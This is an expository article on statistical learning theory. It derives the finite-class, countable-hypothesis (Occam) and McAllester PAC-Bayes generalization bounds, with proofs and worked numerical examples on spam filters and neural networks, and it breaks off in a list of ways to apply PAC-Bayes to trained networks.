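# The Countable Hypothesis Bound and PAC-Bayes Guarantees with Priors over Data

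## Risk, training error and the problem a bound must solve

A generalization bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. It usually states that, with a given probability such as 95%, the error on new data is at most the training error plus a correction. The correction shrinks as the training set grows, and it also depends on how much freedom the learning algorithm had in choosing the model. Bounds differ mainly in how they measure that freedom. The countable hypothesis bound and the PAC-Bayes theorem, which David McAllester proved in the late 1990s, derive this measure from a prior, a probability distribution over prediction rules that does not depend on the training sample. For neural networks, the prior is usually a distribution over the network's weights, but it can also describe the data from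 which the network learns.

The "PAC" in PAC-Bayes stands for "probably approximately correct", a framework for learning that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. "Approximately" refers to the correction, and "probably" to the stated probability.

### Risk and empirical risk

For a spam filter, the data distribution D is the probability distribution over emails paired with their correct labels, spam or not spam. Nobody knows D, but the developer has a training sample S of n labelled emails, x₁ to xₙ, which the theory assumes are independent draws from D. A hypothesis h is a fixed prediction rule, such as a neural network with its weights set, that assigns a label to every possible email.

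A loss function ℓ(h, x) scores the rule h on one labelled email x. The usual choice for a classifier is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. A user who is more concerned about losing genuine mail could instead set the loss to 1 for marking genuine mail as spam and 0.1 for missing spam. The derivations below require a bounded loss, which is assumed to lie in [0, 1]. For a loss in an interval of width Δ, one multiplies the square-root corrections by Δ.

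The risk of h is its average loss over the whole distribution, and the empirical risk is its average loss on the sample:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h, x)] for x drawn from D

R̂(h) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h, x₁) + … + ℓ(h, xₙ)]

With the zero-one loss, R(h) is the probability that the filter mislabels the next email, and R̂(h) is its training error. The difference R(h) − R̂(h) is the generalization gap. The developer can compute R̂(h) but not R(h). Adding an upper limit on the gap to R̂(h) gives an upper limit on R(h).

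### A hypothesis fixed in advance

Suppose the developer downloads a finished filter whose makers never saw the sample, and runs it on the n emails. Each email is then like the flip of a biased coin that comes up "error" with probability R(h), and the empirical risk is the fraction of errors in n independent flips. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a fraction can fall below the true probability. For every ε > 0,

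P( R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Seldin (2025) proves it in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* using Markov's inequality, which bounds by 1/c the probability that a non-negative random quantity reaches c times its mean. He applies this to the exponential of the total deviation, exp(λn(R(h) − R̂(h))), for some λ > 0. Because the losses are independent, the mean of that exponential is a product of n factors, one for each email, and for losses in [0, 1] each factor is at most exp(λ²/8). The probability of a gap of ε or more is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − nλε). This is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²).

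Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the form that the later bounds use. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the correction is about 0.012. A filter that mislabels 3% of the sample has a risk of at most 4.2%, at 95% confidence. The 95% refers to the random draw of the sample, since R(h) is a fixed number. At most one sample in twenty would give an error rate more than 0.012 below R(h).

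Halving the correction takes four times as many emails, but the correction grows only slowly as the required confidence rises. Lowering the failure probability from one in twenty to one in a million raises the correction from 0.012 to just 0.026. The bounds that follow all exploit this slow growth.

The proof relies on the examples being independent. If a fault in the mail server fills the sample with 10,000 copies of one randomly drawn email, a filter with a risk of 1/2 has an empirical risk of either 0 or 1. The empirical risk is then off by 1/2, however many copies there are.

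### A hypothesis picked because it fits

The developer or the training algorithm picks a trained filter because it does well on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality does not cover this case because it requires the filter to be fixed in advance.

An extreme example is a filter that works as a lookup table. It stores all n training emails with their labels, returns the stored label for any of those emails, and labels everything else "not spam". Its empirical risk is zero. Suppose half of all mail is spam and no message ever recurs word for word. The filter then misses every new spam message, so its risk is 1/2. Putting R̂(h) = 0 into the formula above would give a risk of at most 0.012, which is wrong for every possible sample, not just for an unlucky 5%.

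In Seldin's version, memorizing helps somewhat. The task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day of the month. There are 2n students, and the learner sees n random draws from them. A lookup table that fits those draws perfectly covers at most half of the students, and its predictions for the rest are only guesses, so its risk is at least 1/4 even though its training error is zero.

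The inequality requires the n losses to be independent and to have the risk as their mean, and training can destroy both properties. *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Sutherland, 2025) and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) attribute the problem to dependence, because the chosen hypothesis depends on the entire sample and so its loss on one email depends on all the others. Seldin emphasizes the mean more. Once the sample has determined the choice, training emails are no longer interchangeable with new ones, and the average training loss underestimates the risk. The lookup table violates only the condition on the mean. Its training losses are zero for every sample, so they are constants and therefore independent, but their mean is 0 while the risk is 1/2.

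Picking the best of many hypotheses has the same effect in a milder form. If 1,000 filters each label a sample of ten emails by coin flip, any one filter gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024, but the chance that at least one does is about 62%. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each filter individually, but a developer who reports the best of the thousand is likely to report one that got a perfect score by chance.

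### The union bound and finite classes

The standard solution is to bound the gap for every hypothesis that training could return, not just the one it does return. The set of all these hypotheses is the hypothesis class H. If, with high probability, no member of H has a large gap, then the trained hypothesis does not have one either, regardless of how the algorithm found it.

The tool for this is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. Suppose H is finite, with |H| members. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each member separately, with a failure probability of δ/|H| instead of δ. The |H| failure probabilities add up to δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

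R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

This is the finite-class bound. It differs from the bound for a single hypothesis only by the term ln|H|, and the logarithm keeps that term small for classes of moderate size. With 10,000 emails and 95% confidence, the correction is 0.012 for a single filter, 0.022 for a choice among a thousand filters, and 0.029 for a choice among a million.

When the chosen hypothesis makes no training errors at all, a sharper version holds. A filter with a risk above ε gets n independent emails right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than exp(−nε). Adding this up over the class and setting the total equal to δ gives the result that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states for this case:

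R(h) ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a million filters and 10,000 emails, the limit is now 0.0017 instead of 0.029. Both versions contain the same term for the size of the class, ln|H|.

Machine learning practitioners often rely on the finite-class bound without naming it. A developer who trains 50 filters on one set of emails and then picks the best on a separate validation set of 10,000 is choosing from a class of 50, and the correction is 0.019. If another 10,000 emails have played no part in any choice, the chosen filter counts as fixed in advance for those emails, and the correction drops back to 0.012. Seldin warns that once a developer compares two methods on a "test set" and keeps the better one, it has become a validation set, whatever the developer calls it.

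Princeton University's *Basics of generalization theory* concedes that an experimenter can measure the generalization gap by holding out some data, without a bound that uses training error. It gives the purpose of the theory as understanding which choices of architecture, algorithm and data make a model generalize. A held-out set measures the gap for one finished model but doesn't explain why the gap is small.

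### What the inequality leaves open

A hypothesis can have a small gap between its training error and its risk and still have a high risk. The coin-flipping filter has a training error near 50% and a risk of 50%, so it generalizes almost perfectly but is useless. The finite-class bound holds for every member of H, and most members of a large class are about as bad. The bound limits the risk to the sum of the training error and the correction, so the learning algorithm must find a hypothesis with low training error for the bound to guarantee a low risk.

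The guarantee also applies only when the same distribution D produces both the sample and the future emails. Seldin gives the example of a language model that learns from The Wall Street Journal and is then applied to Twitter, where its accuracy may drop sharply although both are in English. Spammers change their wording to defeat the filters in use, so a correction of 0.012 that holds for last year's mail is not guaranteed to hold for next year's, however large the sample.

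### Why counting fails for large networks

A computer stores each of a network's weights with a limited number of bits, so every class used in practice is finite, as both Sutherland and Wilson point out. The finite-class bound therefore applies even to networks whose weights are nominally real numbers, but the class can be very large. A file of L bits can hold at most 2^L different networks, so ln|H| can be as large as L · ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit of storage. The table gives the correction for classes of increasing size, again with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence.

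| Class | Number of hypotheses | ln\|H\| | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter, fixed in advance | 1 | 0 | 0.012 |
| A million filters | 10⁶ | 13.8 | 0.029 |
| Rules that fit in 1,000 bits | 2^1,000 | 693 | 0.19 |
| All even/odd tables for 20,000 student IDs | 2^20,000 | 13,863 | 0.83 |
| Networks that fit in 100 megabytes | 2^800,000,000 | 554,517,744 | 167 |

The limit of 0.83 for the student tables is consistent with their true risk of at least 1/4, but it is worse than the error rate of a coin flip. The last row's bound of 167 is vacuous, meaning that it is no better than the worst value the loss can take, which is 1 for an error rate.

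The correction reaches 1 when ln|H| is about 2n, or roughly 2.9 bits of storage per training example. One example in Princeton University's notes is the class of networks with k weights rounded to 8-bit integers, which has 2^(8k) members. The bound is useful only if such a network has fewer than about 0.36 weights per example, or some 3,600 weights for 10,000 emails. Deep networks far exceed this limit. According to the doctoral thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), state-of-the-art networks typically have millions more parameters than training examples, and the larger ones tend to generalize better. Sutherland calculates that this kind of argument requires about 28 billion examples to guarantee, with only 50% confidence, that training finds a 100-megabyte network within 0.2 of the best one in its class.

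A vacuous bound is compatible with any risk, including a very low one, so none of this is evidence that large networks generalize badly.

Part of the looseness comes from the union bound. Sutherland observes that if one weight changes by 0.00001, the calculation treats the result as a separate hypothesis with its own chance of failure, although the two networks make almost the same errors. A more careful method could count such near-duplicates once, but that would not be enough, because a class of large networks also contains networks that act as lookup tables. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained standard image classifiers to fit random labels. A class that can fit any labelling of the sample includes members with zero training error and a high risk, and a correction that is the same for every member has to be large enough for those too.

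The solution is to give the hypotheses unequal shares of δ. The proof of the finite-class bound split δ into |H| equal shares, but the union bound only requires that the shares sum to at most δ. In Wilson's view, it was a mistake to measure the number of hypotheses, because what matters is which of them were likely before the data came in.

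## The countable hypothesis bound

The countable hypothesis bound gives each hypothesis h a share of the failure probability δ in proportion to its prior probability P(h), and a larger share means a smaller correction. The class H may be infinite as long as it is countable, meaning that its members can be arranged in a numbered list. The set of all computer programs is countable, because every program is a finite string of symbols.

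Let P be a probability distribution over H that does not depend on the sample. For a loss in [0, 1], with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n examples, every h in H satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The complexity term ln(1/P(h)) replaces the ln|H| of the finite-class bound. It depends on the individual hypothesis, so two hypotheses in the same class can have very different corrections. With 10,000 emails and 95% confidence, the correction is 0.014 for a filter with a prior probability of 1/2 and 0.029 for one with a prior probability of one in a million. A prior probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ raises it to only 0.11.

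### The proof

The proof is that of the finite-class bound with P(h)·δ in place of δ/|H|. By Hoeffding's inequality, the gap of one hypothesis h reaches t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to P(h)·δ and solving for t gives the correction for h:

t(h) = √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The gap of h therefore reaches t(h) with probability at most P(h)·δ. By the union bound, the probability that this happens for at least one hypothesis is at most

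Σ P(h)·δ = δ · Σ P(h) ≤ δ

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every hypothesis has a gap below its own t(h), including the trained one.

The proof needs P to be independent of the sample at this step because Hoeffding's inequality applies here only if t(h) is a fixed number. If P could depend on the sample, a developer could put all of P on the lookup table that memorized the training emails. The table's complexity term would then be zero, and the bound would fail for every sample.

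The last step requires the prior probabilities to sum to at most 1. If a developer gave each of a million filters a weight of 1/1,000, the weights would sum to 1,000. At δ = 0.05, the proof would then show only that the probability of failure is at most 50, which is true of any probability. If the sum is below 1, the bound still holds, but part of δ is unused.

### Uniform priors and infinite lists

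If H is finite and P gives every member the same probability, 1/|H|, the complexity term is ln|H| and the result is the finite-class bound. An infinite class has no uniform prior, because equal positive weights would sum to infinity. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, suggest giving the kth hypothesis a weight that decreases with k, such as 6/(π²k²) or 2^(−k).

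With the weights 6/(π²k²), the complexity term is 2 ln k + 0.5. For the thousandth filter on the list and 10,000 emails, the correction is 0.029, compared with 0.022 for a uniform prior over the first thousand. Unlike the uniform prior, these weights allow an infinite list. The weights 2^(−k) fall much faster and give the thousandth filter a correction of 0.19.

### Code lengths as priors

For programs and other rules that people can write down, the length of the description provides a prior. A code describes each hypothesis with a string of bits, called its codeword. The code must be prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of a longer one. *Error Bounds in Countably Infinite Spaces* (Nowak and Haupt, 2004) illustrates this with four symbols. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 1110 for A, B, C and D are prefix-free, and a reader can separate them because each one ends at its first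 zero. With the codewords 0, 010, 01 and 10 instead, the string 010 could mean B, CA or AD.

The lengths L₁, L₂, … of the descriptions in a prefix-free code satisfy the Kraft inequality:

2^(−L₁) + 2^(−L₂) + … ≤ 1

The proof uses repeated tosses of a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1, that stop as soon as the results spell out a complete description. Because no description begins with another, the tosses never stop partway through a description, so they produce a given description of L bits with probability 2^(−L). These outcomes are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most 1. For the four codewords above, the sum is 15/16, and the missing 1/16 is the probability of four 1s in a row, which match no codeword.

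One can therefore set P(h) = 2^(−L), where L is the code length of h. The complexity term becomes L · ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Conversely, for any set of lengths that satisfies the Kraft inequality, there is a prefix-free code with those lengths. Any prior P thus yields a code in which h has length log₂(1/P(h)) bits, rounded up.

Nowak and Haupt apply this to classifiers that divide the range of inputs into k equal parts and assign a label to each. For example, a spam filter could use only the fraction of capital letters in an email. The code for a classifier with k parts has 2k bits: k − 1 ones and a zero to specify the number of parts, then k bits for the labels. For 16 parts and 10,000 emails, the correction is 0.035. A developer who committed to 16 parts in advance would need only the 16 label bits, for a correction of 0.027. The longer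 code covers every k, so the developer can choose the number of parts after looking at the data.

Ordinary computer files are not prefix-free, because one file can be the beginning of another. One solution is to define the prior by first picking a file length of C bits with probability 6/(π²C²) and then picking one of the 2^C files of that length at random. The complexity term is then C · ln 2 + 2 ln C + 0.5. Wilson uses essentially this formula, without the 0.5, to turn the size of a stored model into a bound.

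### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has a prefix-free description of 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, and the sample contains 60,000 examples. The complexity term is 10,000 · ln 2 ≈ 6,931. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the correction is

√( (6,931 + 3) / 120,000 ) ≈ 0.24

If the classifier misclassifies 2% of the training examples, its risk is at most 26%. This guarantee is nonvacuous but weak. The code length dominates the correction, so lowering the confidence parameter δ from 0.05 to one in a million changes it only in the fourth decimal place. A description with a quarter of the bits would halve the correction.

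The same code may also contain descriptions of 100-megabyte networks. The finite-class bound for a class that includes all those networks would give a correction of 68 here, even if training returned the 10,000-bit classifier. In the countable bound, only the bits of the trained hypothesis count, so the long descriptions do not affect the correction for short ones. The correction still reaches 1 at about 2.9 bits per training example, as in the finite case.

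Memorizing the training data requires a long description. A lookup table must store at least one bit per training email for the label, so its description length L is at least n, and the correction is at least √(ln 2 / 2), or about 0.59, for every sample size. This is consistent with the table's true risk of 1/2.

In *Introduction to Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz takes all Python programs as the class and points to an apparent contradiction. The bound gives a guarantee for every program in the class, but by the no-free-lunch theorem, no algorithm can learn so rich a class from a number of examples fixed in advance. The two are consistent because the number of examples the bound requires depends on the program. For the 10,000-bit classifier, a correction of 0.1 takes about 347,000 examples, and longer programs need more, without limit.

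### Zero training error

The sharper finite-class bound for hypotheses without training errors carries over in the same way, with P(h)·δ in place of δ/|H|. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h with R̂(h) = 0 satisfies

R(h) ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n

The table compares the two forms for 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Code length in bits | Complexity term | Correction, any training error | Limit on risk, zero training error |
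|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 0.025 | 0.0012 |
| 1,000 | 693 | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 6,931 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 69,315 | 0.76 | 1.16 |

The advantage is large for short descriptions and disappears when both forms reach 0.5, which is the error rate of a coin flip.

A classifier that makes a few training errors falls between the two cases. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, derives both forms from a single bound on the tail of the binomial distribution. A slightly looser version of it is easier to write down. For every h whose risk exceeds its empirical risk, with R and R̂ short for R(h) and R̂(h),

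R̂ · ln(R̂/R) + (1 − R̂) · ln((1 − R̂)/(1 − R)) ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n

One solves this numerically for the largest R that satisfies it. If the 10,000-bit classifier has a training error of 1%, its risk is bounded by 14%, compared with 25% from the square-root form. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that errors can have, which occurs at an error rate of 1/2, so it is loose for accurate classifiers.

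### How tight the bound is

Langford also proved that nobody can improve the binomial version much without further information about the problem. The proof uses a task in which each classifier reads a different feature of the input, and the features make their errors independently. Langford sets each classifier's risk at the limit the bound gives for a chosen number of training errors. The risk of at least one classifier then reaches or exceeds its bound with probability at least δ − δ². For δ = 0.05, this minimum probability is 4.75%, while the theorem allows up to 5%.

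The union bound is nearly tight in this construction because the classifiers fail independently, whereas the failures of near-duplicate networks overlap. A better bound for a large network has to use this overlap or some other structure in the problem.

Langford tested the bound on decision trees, which classify an input by asking a sequence of questions about it. The code for a tree was the list of choices the learning algorithm made while building it, such as "second option, third option, first option". On several public data sets, Langford compared the guarantee from training on all the data and applying this bound with the guarantee from training on 80% and testing on the other 20%. The bound was never vacuous, and on some of the smaller data sets it gave a better guarantee than the held-out test.

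### The prior does not have to be true

The bound does not require a correct prior, or one that the training algorithm used. Wilson lists the common belief that it does among the misconceptions about such bounds. The prior need not have generated the true hypothesis or even give it a positive probability, and training can ignore it. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) likewise assumes no relation between the prior P and the data distribution D. In Bayesian statistics, by contrast, a prior usually expresses beliefs about how the data came about, and the conclusions depend on those beliefs. Langford puts the word "prior" in quotation marks because of this difference.

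This follows from the proof, which requires only that P be independent of the sample and sum to at most 1. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not false. Suppose two developers encode the same trained classifier with different codes, both fixed in advance, and one needs 10,000 bits while the other needs 40,000. With 60,000 examples, their corrections are 0.24 and 0.48, and each is valid at 95% confidence.

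A developer can use the prior in training by searching for the hypothesis that minimizes the right-hand side of the bound. This is a version of the minimum description length principle, which trades training error against code length. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that an exhaustive search is infeasible, because there are about 2^1,000 programs of up to 1,000 bits. McAllester notes that the guarantee still holds for whatever hypothesis an incomplete search finds.

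Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also discuss an objection to reading the bound as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. Code length depends on the language. If one language gives h a much longer description than h′, another could give h a description of 3 bits and h′ one of 100,000. They answer that neither hypothesis inherently generalizes better, and that the bound holds because the developer chooses the language before seeing the sample. A prefix-free code has at most 2^L descriptions of up to L bits, so it is unlikely that any of these few hypotheses fits a large sample by luck. The same is true of any other set of hypotheses of that size, if the developer chooses it in advance.

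Using a general-purpose programming language limits the arbitrariness. Wilson favours the Solomonoff prior, which is based on the Kolmogorov complexity K(h), the length of the shortest program that produces h. No algorithm can compute K(h) in general, but the length of any known program for h is an upper limit on K(h) and gives a valid but looser bound. Switching to another language changes K(h) by at most the length of a program that translates between the two. Wilson puts this length at kilobytes at most and considers it negligible next to terabytes of training data. It can matter for smaller samples, since one extra kilobyte would raise the correction in the worked example from 0.24 to 0.32.

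### Origins

The connection between short descriptions and learning goes back to *Occam's razor* (1987), in which Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth showed that an efficient method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits all the observations is also a learning algorithm in Valiant's sense. The reason is that with zero training error, the bound on the risk is roughly L · ln 2 / n, which goes to zero if the description grows more slowly than the sample. A lookup table's description grows in proportion to the sample, so its bound does not go to zero. Board and Pitt later proved a converse: for many classes, the existence of any efficient learning algorithm implies the existence of such an "Occam algorithm". *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023) showed that their definition of learning is equivalent to the one that Blumer and colleagues used.

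Blumer and colleagues' argument treats all hypotheses up to a given length alike, so it is still a form of the finite-class bound. According to McAllester, two results from 1991 came closer to the countable bound. Linial, Mansour and Rivest gave a guarantee that depends on a hypothesis's position in a numbered list. Barron's guarantee has nearly the same formula as the countable bound, but it limits the average risk over all samples in terms of the true risks, which are unknown, so a developer cannot compute it from the data.

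McAllester noted the countable bound for an arbitrary prior in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998). The 2003 paper restates it, describes it as "a simple combination of Chernoff and union bounds", and calls ln(1/P(h)) the description length of the hypothesis. Langford calls it the Occam's Razor Bound. Langford's thesis, *Quantitatively Tight Sample Complexity Bounds*, describes the finite-class bound as being of little practical interest because it does not reflect that some hypotheses matter more than others.

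The version in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook has L + ln(2/δ) where the formula above has L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ). The 2 in ln(2/δ) is there because their theorem bounds the gap in both directions, and they replace L · ln 2 with L for simplicity. In the worked example, their formula gives 0.29 instead of 0.24.

In all these versions, the bound is vacuous for a prior that spreads its probability smoothly over continuous parameters, because each hypothesis then has a prior probability of zero and ln(1/P(h)) is infinite. McAllester's PAC-Bayes theorem avoids this by bounding the average risk of a distribution over hypotheses.

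## McAllester's PAC-Bayes theorem

A prior over the weights of a neural network is typically a normal distribution for each weight. Each individual weight vector then has probability zero, but a region around the trained weights can have positive probability, and McAllester's theorem uses such regions.

### The randomized predictor

The theorem involves two distributions over the hypothesis class. The prior P is independent of the sample, as before. The posterior Q is any distribution that the developer or the training algorithm chooses after seeing the sample, such as the trained weights plus random noise. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, point out that Q may differ from the Bayesian posterior derived from P.

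Q defines a randomized predictor. For each new email, it draws a fresh hypothesis from Q and outputs that hypothesis's label. Its risk and empirical risk are averages over Q:

R(Q) = E[R(h)] and R̂(Q) = E[R̂(h)], for h drawn from Q

The literature also calls R(Q) the Gibbs risk.

### KL divergence

The complexity term of the theorem is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of Q from P:

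KL(Q‖P) = E[ln(Q(h)/P(h))], for h drawn from Q

For continuous distributions, Q(h) and P(h) are probability densities. The divergence is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives positive probability to a set of hypotheses with prior probability zero. Because the logarithm is natural, the divergence is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose Q is the prior restricted to a region of prior probability μ. Inside the region, the density of Q is P(h)/μ, so that the total is 1. The ratio Q(h)/P(h) is therefore 1/μ for every hypothesis that Q can produce, and

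KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/μ)

For a region that holds one millionth of the prior, the complexity term is ln(10⁶), or about 13.8 nats, whether the region contains one hypothesis, a billion or a continuum. The countable bound has the same complexity term for a single hypothesis with a prior probability of one in a million.

### Three forms of the theorem

According to McAllester, the first version of the theorem, from 1998, covered only restricted priors of this kind. The 1999 version extended it to arbitrary posteriors. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives it in the following form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n examples, every distribution Q satisfies

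R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2)·ln n + 8) / (2n − 1) )

The inequality holds for all Q at once, so the developer may choose Q after seeing the sample. McAllester's 2003 paper reduced (5/2)·ln n + 8 to ln n + 2. This square-root form is the easiest to read because it has the same structure as the countable bound, with KL(Q‖P) in place of ln(1/P(h)).

Langford and Seeger found a tighter form, which Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, improved further. It measures the distance between the two error rates with the binary KL divergence, the same expression that appears in Langford's version of the countable bound:

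kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

where kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). This is the form to use for a numerical guarantee on a finished predictor. A computer finds the largest R(Q) that satisfies the inequality. It is never looser than a square-root bound with the same logarithmic term, because Pinsker's inequality states that kl(q‖p) is at least 2(p − q)².

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, derive a slightly looser formula that needs no numerical solution. With C for the right-hand side of the kl form,

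R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + C + √(2·R̂(Q)·C)

When the empirical risk is zero, only C remains, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

Olivier Catoni's linear form contains a positive number λ that the developer fixes before seeing the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / λ

Its main use is as a training objective. For a given λ, the developer only has to minimize R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ. The exact solution is the Gibbs posterior, whose density is proportional to P(h)·exp(−λR̂(h)). A small λ keeps Q close to the prior, and a large λ concentrates Q on the hypotheses with the lowest training error.

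The table compares the limits on R(Q) for 60,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and an empirical risk of 1%. The last column assumes that the developer happened to fix the best λ for that row.

| KL(Q‖P) in nats | McAllester, 1999 | kl form | Linear form, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8 | 3.1% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| 693 | 8.8% | 3.4% | 8.6% |
| 6,931 | 25.1% | 14.2% | 25.0% |

The best λ is √(8n·(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))), which turns the last two terms of the linear form into √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). This λ depends on Q and hence on the sample, so the developer cannot simply insert it. Alquier describes the usual remedy, which is to apply the bound to each value in a grid and use a union bound to account for choosing among them. For n = 60,000 examples, the powers of e from 1 to n give 12 values, which adds ln 12, or 2.5 nats, to the complexity term. If the best λ lies within the range of the grid, some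 grid value is within a factor of √e of it, and the mismatch increases the correction by at most 13%.

Catoni also proved a nonlinear bound for a fixed λ. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that a version of it with ln(2√n) added to the complexity term holds for all λ at once and is exactly as tight as the kl form. A Gibbs posterior therefore also minimizes the kl form, which is otherwise hard to optimize because it is not convex in Q.

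### A proof of the linear form

The proof combines an inequality about KL divergence with the exponential moment from the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. Alquier gives essentially this argument.

**Change of measure.** Let f be any bounded function on the hypothesis class. Then every distribution Q satisfies

E_Q[f(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(f(h))]

where the subscripts show which distribution h comes from. This is one half of a formula by Donsker and Varadhan. To prove it, define a distribution G that reweights the prior by exp(f):

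G(h) = P(h)·exp(f(h)) / E_P[exp(f(h))]

Inserting G into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(Q‖G) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[f(h)] + ln E_P[exp(f(h))]

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least zero, which is the claim. Equality holds when Q = G.

The inequality transfers a statement about the prior P to every posterior Q, with KL(Q‖P) as an added term. P is independent of the sample, so one can analyse averages over P with ordinary probability theory. Averages over Q are harder to analyse directly because Q depends on the sample.

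**Exponential moment.** Apply the inequality to f(h) = λ(R(h) − R̂(h)). For a single fixed hypothesis and a loss in [0, 1], the proof of Hoeffding's inequality shows that the average over samples satisfies

E_S[exp(λ(R(h) − R̂(h)))] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n))

This holds for each h, so it also holds on average over h drawn from P. Since P does not depend on the sample, the order of the two averages does not matter:

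E_S[ E_P[exp(λ(R(h) − R̂(h)))] ] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n))

**Markov's inequality.** The inner average is a non-negative random quantity that depends only on the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most 1/δ times the limit on its mean:

ln E_P[exp(λ(R(h) − R̂(h)))] ≤ λ²/(8n) + ln(1/δ)

**Conclusion.** For every sample that satisfies this last inequality, the change of measure gives

λ(R(Q) − R̂(Q)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + λ²/(8n) + ln(1/δ)

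Dividing by λ yields the linear form. The set of bad samples has probability at most δ and does not depend on Q, which is why the bound holds for all posteriors at once. ∎

The same steps prove the other forms with a different function f. Rivasplata and colleagues turn this into a template for choosing a convex function of the risk and the empirical risk and bounding its exponential moment. For f(h) = n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)), Maurer showed that the moment is at most 2√n, which produces the term ln(2√n/δ). Jensen's inequality then replaces the average of kl over Q with kl of the averages. McAllester's 2003 proof uses (2n − 1) times the squared gap, whose exponential moment is at most 4n. The ln n in the square-root form comes from this moment, but that form has no λ to choose.

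### Point masses, noise and rounding

If the class is countable, Q can put all its probability on one hypothesis h. Then R(Q) = R(h), and KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)). With Maurer's logarithmic term, the square-root form becomes

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

This is the countable bound with an extra term of ln(2√n), which is 6.2 nats for 60,000 examples. The correction for the earlier 10,000-bit classifier stays at 0.24, while the correction for a hypothesis with a prior probability of one in a million rises from 0.012 to 0.014. Alquier shows that with a uniform prior, the linear form recovers the finite-class bound exactly, because the best λ is then the same for every hypothesis and the developer can compute it in advance.

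McAllester notes that the theorem can improve on the countable bound even for countable classes, if Q spreads over many hypotheses with similar training errors. Suppose that 2^9,000 descriptions of 10,000 bits each produce networks that make almost the same predictions. The union bound counts these near-duplicates separately, which makes it looser. If Q is a point mass on one of them, its KL divergence from the prior is 6,931 nats. Together they have a prior probability of 2^(−1,000), so if Q is instead the prior restricted to this set, the divergence is only 693 nats, and the correction drops from 0.24 to 0.077.

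This also suggests a simple alternative to the Gibbs posterior. McAllester restricts the prior to the hypotheses whose training error lies in a band of width 1/n. Under mild conditions, the best such band gives nearly the smallest bound that any posterior can achieve. The guarantee is then approximately

r + √( ln(1/p(r)) / (2n) )

where r is the training error and p(r) is the density of the prior at that level of training error. A large class can therefore have a small bound, provided that a sufficient share of the prior fits the sample.

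On a continuous class, a point mass has infinite KL divergence from the prior because it gives probability 1 to a set of prior probability zero. For example, suppose a single weight has a uniform prior P between −1 and 1. If Q is uniform on an interval of width w inside that range, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(2/w). The divergence is 5.3 nats at a width of 0.01 and grows by 2.3 nats with each further decimal digit of precision. Specifying the weight exactly would take infinitely many digits, so the divergence would be infinite.

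An ordinary training run returns one exact weight vector, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it under a continuous prior. Practitioners have two ways around this:

- They add noise to the trained weights, typically from a normal distribution, and use the resulting distribution as Q. More noise lowers the KL divergence but usually raises the empirical risk, so the bound is small only if the network still works well with imprecise weights.
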